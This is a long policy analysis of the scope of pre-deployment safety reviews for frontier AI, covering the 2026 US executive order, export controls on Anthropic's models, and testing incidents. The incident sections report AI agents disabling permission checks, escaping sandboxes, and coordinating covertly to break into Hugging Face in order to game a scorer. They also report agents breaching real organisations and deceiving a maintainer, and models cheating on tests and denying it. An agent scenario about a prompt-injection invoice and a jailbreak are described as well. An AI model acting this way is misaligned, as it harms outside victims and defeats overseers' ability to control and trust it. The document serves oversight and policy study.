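# The Scope of Pre-Deployment Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Developers

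## What a pre-deployment safety review is and what it can cover

A pre-deployment safety review assesses whether an artificial intelligence model is safe enough to put into use. The developer usually does most of the work, and a government body or an outside evaluator may do part of it. The practice developed around frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A company that trains them is called a frontier developer.

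The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) was an early catalogue of nine kinds of safety process, including risk assessment before release. It did not require any of them. Reviews have since grown long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models, runs to more than 200 pages.

There is less agreement about what reviewers should look at. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills, codes and proposals up to June 2026. These largely agreed on how to govern a model but disagreed on what to govern, including which companies besides the developer should have duties.

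### How a review proceeds

Reviewers start with threat modelling, working out with specialists how a model could contribute to serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Then they test whether the model has the abilities that such a harm would require. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three common methods in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The one that takes the least effort is to compare the new model with one already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the developer can infer that it adds little risk. If the comparison is inconclusive, testers look for bottlenecks, the obstacles that specialists think stop most attackers, such as the need for practical laboratory skill, and check whether the model removes them. If no bottleneck seems to remain, testers can simulate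 a large part of the attack. Novices attempt the core steps with and without the model, and the difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps.

Developers usually decide in advance what level of capability will require stronger protection. OpenAI places a model at its highest level of cyber risk if the model meets either of two conditions. One is that it can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them, without human help.

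The review then covers the safeguards, which are the model's training to refuse harmful requests, the filters around it, and the checks on who may hold an account. Red teams, which are people or automated systems acting as attackers, try to get past these safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, warns that a failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low. Red-teaming results also depend on the make-up of the red team, the number of attack rounds, and the tools the model can use.

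Someone then has to judge the remaining risk. Some developers do this in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The judgement can depend on fine distinctions. Anthropic, for example, concluded "with some uncertainty" that its new model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Outsiders have little influence at this stage because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

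The last step is to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. A developer can restrict a model in many ways, such as releasing it in stages to small groups or offering access only through an online service that the developer controls. Anthropic made two decisions about the same set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It released Fable 5.1 to the general public with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users with looser safeguards. A dangerous test result doesn't have to keep a model off the market. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after the model had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the protections that the company strengthened before the release.

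### Five objects of review

Most of the work described so far is model-level review, which examines a single trained model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. *Auditing large language models* (2023), an early blueprint for outside scrutiny, made this the middle of three layers, between audits of the company that builds the model and audits of the applications that run on it.

Product-level review examines a finished application, including its prompts, tools, data and users. When Anthropic tested its model in its own chat application, the application's standing safety instructions measurably improved how the model handled harmful requests compared with the bare model.

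A developer-level review covers the company's practices as a whole: its security, governance, staff incentives, and internal use of its own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders with access to non-public information assess both systems and practices.

The supply chain is the set of outside firms and components a developer depends on, such as cloud hosts, data suppliers, software packages and evaluation contractors. Downstream deployment covers anyone other than the developer using the model, modifying it or building it into something else. Reviewing it overlaps with product-level review but is broader. A product reviewer examines one application in detail, while a reviewer of downstream deployment looks across the developer's customers to learn who they are, what they have changed and whether the developer has told them enough about the model's limits.

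Audits of the company and audits of the model can overlap. *Auditing large language models* acknowledges that training data belongs in both, because collecting data is a company process and the data shapes what the model does.

### When the review takes place

The timing of a review is a separate choice from its scope. The UK government document recommended a first risk assessment before training, because a dangerous model can leak or be stolen before its developer releases it.

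A second opportunity for review comes before the developer's own staff start using the model. OpenAI now has a "blocking" evaluation at this point, which checks the model's alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developers intend) before staff may use it. There is a case for checking this early because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes, models inside a company often run in a different configuration from the public version and with privileged access, where no outsider can see what goes wrong. Most legal duties nevertheless begin at external release, though some of that gap may depend on how the laws are interpreted. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed more than 20 legal texts for *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) and found that in most of them "deploy" could extend beyond public or commercial release.

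Safety reviews usually take place before release, which is why they are called pre-deployment reviews. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to relying so heavily on reviews at that stage. It argues that no other safety-critical industry would accept a test of the finished product without an examination of the decisions that went into making it.

After release, reviewers can run assessments at intervals or monitor continuously. A substantial change, such as further training or access to new tools, may warrant a new assessment. Reviewers can examine any of the five objects at any of these points. For example, they might check a data supplier before training and a cloud host a year after launch.

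### An invented release

Suppose a developer finishes training a model and uses it inside the company for three months, mainly to write and run code. The developer hires a contractor to test the model for dangerous abilities, and a cloud company hosts it. The developer then sells access to a software firm, which builds a scheduling agent for a hospital. The agent, a program that takes actions by itself, reads referrals, and it books, moves and cancels appointments.

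| Point in the release | A harm that could arise | Review that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Three months of internal use | The model disables a permission check to finish a coding task, and the check stays off | Developer-level review, or a model-level review before internal use |
| Testing by the contractor | The contractor leaves its test environment connected to the internet, and the model breaks into a stranger's server | Supply chain review |
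| Hosting by the cloud company | A cloud employee copies the model's weights and sells them | Supply chain review |
| Sale of access | A user with access talks the model past its refusals and gets help with a cyberattack | Model-level review |
| The hospital scheduling agent | The agent misreads a local abbreviation for "urgent" and keeps moving those patients back | Product-level review; a downstream review could at least flag the hospital use |

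Mild versions of the first two rows have already occurred. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and caught the model working around broken permission controls and, very rarely, launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. Such behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An outside testing partner also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

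The case in the hospital row is the hardest for the developer to foresee. The abbreviation exists only in that hospital's records, so a test of the model alone would include it only by luck. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues more broadly that current evaluations cover underlying models or finished applications but miss the components in between and how they interact.

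Customers cannot easily fill the gap themselves. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. It concludes that such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, which it could use to build its own safety case, and that frontier developers do not currently supply one. The software firm in the invented release would be in a similar position.

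### Narrow and wide scope

A narrow review has advantages. Testers can run an automated benchmark relatively quickly, and they can compare models if they keep the prompts and settings constant. Many applications rely on a few models, so a fault in one model can spread to every product that depends on it, and a developer that finds the fault before release protects all of its customers from it. Responsibility is also clear, because the developer is the company that can change the model.

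A narrow review misses harm that depends on how and where a model is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warm. The models' error rate rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A second study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. The first finding partly reflects poor tests, and a better test of the model alone might have caught the problem. The second is harder to attribute to poor tests, because no laboratory test reproduces everything that real users will type.

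A wider review covers more of these harms but is harder to carry out. *Auditing large language models* calls for auditors of a company to have privileged access to its facilities, documents and staff, which requires confidentiality agreements. The same paper does not propose auditing every firm that builds on a model, because those firms are too many and too scattered. Wide reviews are also difficult to standardise. Reviewers can give two models the same test, but they can't do that with two companies' security cultures or two hospitals' booking systems. Even for models, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem how developers could apply criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them.

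If the review before release had to cover the hospital's scheduling, the developer would also be held responsible for records it has never seen and a firm it does not run. It might respond by refusing to sell to hospitals or by demanding control over how its customers work, and the software firm might test less carefully because it believed someone upstream had already done so. But if nobody upstream checks, the firm receives a component that it cannot inspect. A developer-level review would probably still miss the misread abbreviation, but it partly addresses this problem. Reviewers can check how the developer deals with other organizations, including what isolation its contract with the tester requires and what it tells customers about known weaknesses, without inspecting each organization.

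### Binding and non-binding instruments

Whether a company must undergo a safety review depends on whether the review is based on a law, a voluntary framework, a technical standard or a pledge. A law binds everyone it covers, and a public authority or a court can penalise a breach. A voluntary framework is a set of procedures that a company writes or adopts for itself and can normally revise or abandon. A technical standard is a detailed specification, usually from a standards body, that can be used to check a product or an organisation. It becomes compulsory only when a law or a contract requires it. A pledge is a public promise, often made jointly, and a company that breaks one mainly risks embarrassment.

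These instruments can be combined. A law can require a developer to publish its own framework, and a company can follow a voluntary code to meet a legal duty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. It also notes that outside checks on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks remain limited.

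## The US government's voluntary review of single models before release

The US government's scheme for reviewing frontier models before release is voluntary for companies. President Donald Trump created it on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, an instruction to federal agencies. Reviewers examine one model at a time and consider only the help it could give someone attacking computer systems.

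That focus followed Anthropic's April unveiling of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find obscure software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of such flaws, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on the day of the signing.

### What the order provides

The review comes from section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a benchmark and a framework. The NSA handles electronic intelligence, and CISA defends civilian networks.

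The benchmark is a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model that qualifies for review. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order doesn't give a figure for the threshold or list the capabilities that count. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, by the law firm Cooley, contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public.

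Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The government's access is subject to terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

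The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to partners, though press accounts often describe them as the period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October, the government could start examining it on 1 September. The public might get the model weeks after those partners do, and the order sets no limit on that delay.

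Section 3 of the order lets the government see the model but does not provide for officials to pass it, fail it or set conditions. Much of the order is meant to give defenders a head start. Another section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury must also form a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies can coordinate the repair of software flaws.

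Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Section 5 also rules out any right under the order that a company could enforce against the government, so a developer that thought officials had turned the review into a licence could not sue for breach of the disclaimer alone.

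Trump had been due to sign a broader version in May but called it off because he did not want the government to slow innovation. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reported that the May draft asked for access up to 90 days before release. The difference matters because companies now release models in quick succession. OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 in late June and released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so a 90-day review of Astra could have taken up the whole interval. But 30 days may be too short. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, lists three possible gaps in the scheme: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

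### A framework that the White House did not publish

A White House official confirmed that officials had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August the administration briefed a small group of companies at the White House, reportedly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. People familiar with the meeting told the news site Semafor that officials said they would not release the document. The officials also said they would hold a public event to promote it.

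Outsiders therefore know the contents only through unnamed people who heard the briefing. The fullest account is Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Wall Street Journal, 2026). According to his sources, the government asks for a model under the framework only if an American company made it, the company keeps it closed (customers can use it only through the company's own service), and it shows state-of-the-art hacking ability on performance benchmarks. The sources expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to have such models, while SpaceX and Meta might not. They also warned that a company and the White House could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

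Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are exempt. According to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, officials told the companies that the exemption covers their Chinese rivals' models. A voluntary American scheme had little hold over Chinese developers anyway, so the exemption matters mainly for American open models. Officials probably exempted those to help them keep up with cheap Chinese ones such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at the time that open-source AI had a "tremendous role".

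The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. The case for checking before release is stronger for open models than for closed ones, because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw can withdraw a closed model or tighten its filters, but has no such control over copies of published weights on other people's computers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. The best argument for the exemption is that the most capable hacking models have been closed and open models have typically lagged behind, though that gap was already narrowing when officials made the decision.

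The order places the review late in a model's life. A developer may ask for a designation during a model's development, but the government's review window runs up to the planned release to partners. A company could use the model internally for months before that window opens, and section 3 has no provision for reporting that use.

The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, when CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that there was no indication of when it might. No news outlet appears to have reported its publication since. Neither the government nor a company has to disclose the results of a review, or even whether one took place. OpenAI chose to disclose one case. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted Astra, and called the process "productive".

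The order did not require the White House to keep the framework private. Section 3 describes the benchmarking process as classified but does not apply that term to the framework, which is the set of arrangements between companies and the government.

### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the government showed that it could also act without a company's agreement. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different levels of safeguards, as were the 5.1 versions that followed. Fable 5 was already on public sale, and Mythos 5 had gone to a more limited group.

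Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for all users worldwide, as five members of the US Senate (2026) recounted in an August letter to the administration. Its other models stayed available. On 26 June the department let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether.

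Sources differ on whether the shutdown lasted 18 or 19 days. The senators counted 18, from 12 June until the government lifted the controls. For users it lasted 19 days, because access began to return only on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

The department's authority for the directive comes from the Export Administration Regulations, not Executive Order 14409. The department issues these regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to govern the transfer of goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export under these rules, so the directive could cover foreign staff in Anthropic's own offices. The directive was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according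 to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Lawyers and policy analysts doubted that the export rules fit frontier models. The regulations are written for identifiable items that pass from one party to another, but a frontier model usually stays on servers in the United States while people abroad send it questions. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export would then be the weights, the act of answering, or the capability itself. He expects officials to settle the question case by case, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation, until the accumulated decisions work like a rule.

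The reason for the directive is also in dispute, partly because Commerce sent it as a letter and did not publish it. The most common account is that a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 to bypass its safeguards, that might help someone carry out a cyberattack. In this account, Amazon's chief executive then told officials about it. Reddie (2026) follows this account in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that models already on the market for months showed the same behaviour. Hoefer mentions a security researcher who had seen the work and considered it defensive research. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised that concern with the company.

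If the jailbreak account is right, the government stopped the models because of a weakness in their safeguards, whereas the executive order's benchmark measures how capable a model is at cyber tasks. A model could go through the 30-day review, with officials fully aware of its abilities, and still face an export order a week after launch because someone had found a new way around its filters. The senators asked the administration how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from a capability that is dangerous in itself.

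Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, announcing the end of the episode, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The executive order has no approval step, although Lutnick's wording suggests a licence.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6. The senators wrote that OpenAI did so "following discussions with the Administration". *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the most detailed critique of the scheme, reports that the restriction lasted about two weeks. It also reports that roughly 100 organisations have approved access under the government's informal process, and that nobody has published the criteria for choosing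 them.

Officials issued no known directive to OpenAI, and the only instrument that covered such a release was a voluntary framework that they had not yet finished. In De Mooy's account, the government applied pressure and the companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. The timing is consistent with this. OpenAI's main competitor had been unable to sell its best models for two weeks, so OpenAI knew what Commerce could do without receiving a letter itself. The senators evidently suspected such pressure, because they asked which legal powers lay behind changes that officials request informally while an export control remains possible. None of this proves that anyone threatened OpenAI. The company may have shared the government's worries, or may have preferred a short delay to an argument.

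The review is legally voluntary, and a company that ignores the framework faces no penalty under the order. But executives told the Wall Street Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised a safety concern afterwards. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

That description goes slightly beyond the evidence. A licence protects its holder, at least until the authority withdraws it, and a company that completes this review gets no such protection. The Anthropic case also does not show the government punishing a company for staying out, since there was no framework to join in June. The two episodes do show that the government can stop or slow a release by other means, and that companies know it. The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September did not settle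 the matter. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the accord but objects that it leaves unclear when the government may intervene and with what tools.

### Unpublished criteria and the case for secrecy

De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable, since governments have reviewed technologies with military uses for decades. She objects that developers can't tell whether the review applies to their models, and argues that they should be able to predict this before a training run finishes.

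Other regimes have used numerical thresholds to decide which models to cover. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic steps used in training, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A company knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, because more efficient methods can produce the same abilities with less of it, and further training after the main run can add new abilities with little additional computing. De Mooy would use a numerical threshold, or a classified test, only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Reviewers would then test for dangerous capabilities and consider how widely the developer plans to release the model, including whether it will publish the weights.

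There is a good case for keeping part of this secret. If the exact tasks in the NSA's benchmark were published, attackers would learn what the agency thinks a model can do and which kinds of target it worries about. A developer could also train a model on the tasks, or train it to fail them. Publishing detailed results would be worse, because they might show attackers which model to steal or jailbreak. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than 25 other groups, from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, wrote to Trump on 9 September to ask for publication. Even they conceded that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts.

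But this argument applies only to the tasks and the results, and the White House has withheld much more. Export-control rules have long stated the encryption key length or processor speed at which controls begin, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. De Mooy proposes the same division for AI. Officials would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, along with yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing that the government reviewed six models and took 20 days over each.

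Cairncross has given a different reason for avoiding fixed rules, saying that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. His objection applies to thresholds that take years to amend, but it is weaker against publishing a threshold that officials can revise whenever they like. The order already describes the benchmark this way, requiring the agencies to "develop and maintain" it.

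### Time limits, appeals and smaller companies

The order limits the government's access to 30 days, but does not make clear when that period begins, whether officials can extend it, or what happens if they have not finished. De Mooy wants release to be the default when the time runs out. To delay release further, the government would have to name a legal power and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. The senators asked for much the same information, including whether a company can submit technical evidence and ask officials to reconsider.

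Under section 3, a developer does not need the government's permission to release a model, so it can go ahead even if it dislikes what officials tell it. A defender of the order can therefore argue that a voluntary review needs no appeal. That argument does not help a company in Anthropic's position, however, and a company that changed its release after an informal conversation would have no decision to appeal.

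Supporters also point out that a looser scheme avoids formal procedure, which takes time. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* quotes Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcoming the order's "voluntary and phased approach." Companies that can get a quick conversation with officials would probably find it less of a burden than a file of evidence and a hearing.

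Smaller companies are the least likely to have their models reviewed. The coalition's letter warns that a framework shared only with the largest developers could influence the market in their favour and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules that govern them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. A company that has not seen the terms may not volunteer. Unlike a large competitor, it then cannot tell a hospital or a bank that the government has reviewed its model.

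The review also puts large developers of closed models at a disadvantage. Most small developers do not make models that would reach the threshold, and open-weight developers are exempt, so neither group has to delay a release. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, argued that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. The large companies get information and official contacts, but they also bear the delays. Publishing the information would remove most of the unfairness in who has access to it, with little downside.

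The choice of trusted partners could matter more for competition than the review itself. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its rivals has an extra month to repair its systems and learn to use the model. De Mooy calls this an industrial policy without accountability. Customers outside this group risk losing access without warning, as companies that had built Anthropic's models into their software did when Anthropic switched the models off in June. The senators feared that foreign customers would respond by choosing Chinese models, which are cheaper and which American officials cannot switch off.

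### Systems of interacting agents

Another objection would remain even if the government published everything. De Mooy argues that dangerous capabilities increasingly arise from systems in which several models work together as agents, sharing memory, using tools and passing tasks to one another. A test of one model's hacking skill does not measure which agents can call on which others, what data they can reach, or how far one agent's permissions extend to the next, and the risk in these systems depends on all three.

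A hypothetical company uses three agents to pay its suppliers. One reads incoming invoices, another updates the suppliers' bank details, and a third makes the payments. A criminal sends an invoice with a note saying that the supplier has changed banks. The first agent passes the note on as ordinary information, the second updates the record because the request came from an agent it trusted, and the third pays the criminal. All three could run on the same model, and that model might refuse if someone asked it to steal money. Testing the model on a cyber benchmark would not reveal the fault, which is in the permissions between the agents.

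De Mooy proposes extending the designation from the model to the agentic system. Reviewers would examine the software that coordinates the agents, the limits on their tools and data, and how one failure could set off others. Whoever assembles the system would be accountable along with whoever trained the model.

There is no obvious time to review combinations of agents and no obvious company to review. A developer releases a frontier model a few times a year, but its customers can assemble new combinations of agents every day and change them the next. Testing methods are not ready either. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of agents, told the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that older methods check only the final result. If an agent books the right flight, the test records a success, even if the agent made a serious mistake on the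 way.

This is the best argument for the order's narrow remit. A cyber benchmark tests whether a model can find and exploit a particular flaw, and an examiner can usually check the result. A duty to review "the system" might produce a long document with no verifiable result. De Mooy herself does not expect the review to solve the problem, only to acknowledge it. Still, reviewers could examine one part of the problem now. Developers build and run their own multi-agent systems, and OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face in July during an internal test. A reviewer who already has access to the model could ask to see the developer's own agent set-ups without inspecting any customers.

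The review is also limited to cybersecurity. The order does not cover whether a model could help make a biological weapon or whether it acts as its developer intends. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a shift from AI safety, in the sense of making models behave well, towards AI security.

### Who does the reviewing

The order puts the NSA and other security agencies in charge of the work. It gives no named role to the government's civilian testing centre, which is part of the Commerce Department. The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had earlier made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release.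 Under the order, the institute is only one of the bodies the lead agencies consult.

The centre has little capacity to do more. The Associated Press (AP) reported in November 2026 that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute has been acting director since then. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked for more funding for the centre.

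The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly ordered this within days of the signing in June, and by August members of Congress were asking why. A company can still hire a private evaluator for a public, independent opinion of its model, but it can also limit what the evaluator sees or end the arrangement.

In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, in some cases before release, and it still publishes results. In July 2026 it reported on five frontier models tested for cheating on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A model that cheats can score higher than its hacking ability justifies, so the finding affects how much anyone should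 trust a cyber benchmark, whether run before or after release. Because UK AISI published the finding, other testers can check their own results for the same behaviour. The NSA may well check for cheating too, but nobody outside the classified process can find out whether it does.

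## The 2026 incidents that began in training and testing

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outsiders' computer systems during training runs and tests. The federal review takes place shortly before a developer releases a model to its partners. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind the best-documented case, so the review would not have covered it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

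From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. The agents took a limited amount of private data and obtained login credentials for internal systems. OpenAI first blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's fuller account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. The change of wording matters for the scope of safety reviews because a developer has a reason to start release checks early on a model it expects to sell, but no such reason for one it plans to keep internal.

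OpenAI ran the tests on its own infrastructure with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began leaving messages for one another in a shared system, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

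Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes what two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found when OpenAI asked them to investigate. About 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They already had a way to produce the hidden answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make the automated scorer accept answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

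There had been signs for two months, starting on 12 May, when an agent left the first message during a training run. Another agent reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity late that month. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the shared system. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board. OpenAI restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

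Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, having already gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to the company's own agents. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

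The independent investigation was also narrow, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. That left out the training runs in which the behaviour first appeared. It also left out earlier weeks in which the company failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Tests that involved outside partners

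Some of the tests that went wrong involved evaluation contractors, the part of a developer's supply chain that builds or runs its tests.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, along with an unnamed internal model, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 also ran on 15 systems.

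The test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, although the models were told they were in an offline simulation. This account comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga. Given those instructions, a model may have treated a real company as part of the exercise. The incident is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use, but it still shows that the test was unsafe.

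Less is public about the incidents at Google and Meta. The same TechRadar piece reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that Meta disclosed incidents involving its coding model. Neither article identifies the victims or who ran the tests, so it is unclear from these cases whether a reviewer should have looked at the developer or at a contractor.

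AISI, a UK government evaluator, had a similar failure. Its *Incident Report* covers a cyber challenge that it ran 122 times on seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the task. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

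AISI had left internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off, which was common practice among evaluators who wanted to see a model's full ability. Customers could not buy the models in that configuration. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. General security monitoring detected it on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm from the activity, and it notified the software platform GitHub before publishing its report. It also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved.

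### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal belongs to the government agency Services Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). TechRadar counts the case among those that arose in training or evaluation, but neither account names the model, so it is hard to tell whether the incident came before or after any release.

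OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, by TechRadar's count. The breach was in June, so the notification came on 24 August at the earliest, at least five weeks after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The Australian government called the disclosure inadequate. METR and Redwood could not have found the incident, because the period they examined began in July. OpenAI's summary of 26 August describes agent activity from May onwards but does not mention the portal.

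### What a reviewer would have had to examine

| Incident | Models involved | Who ran the test | What a reviewer would have had to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
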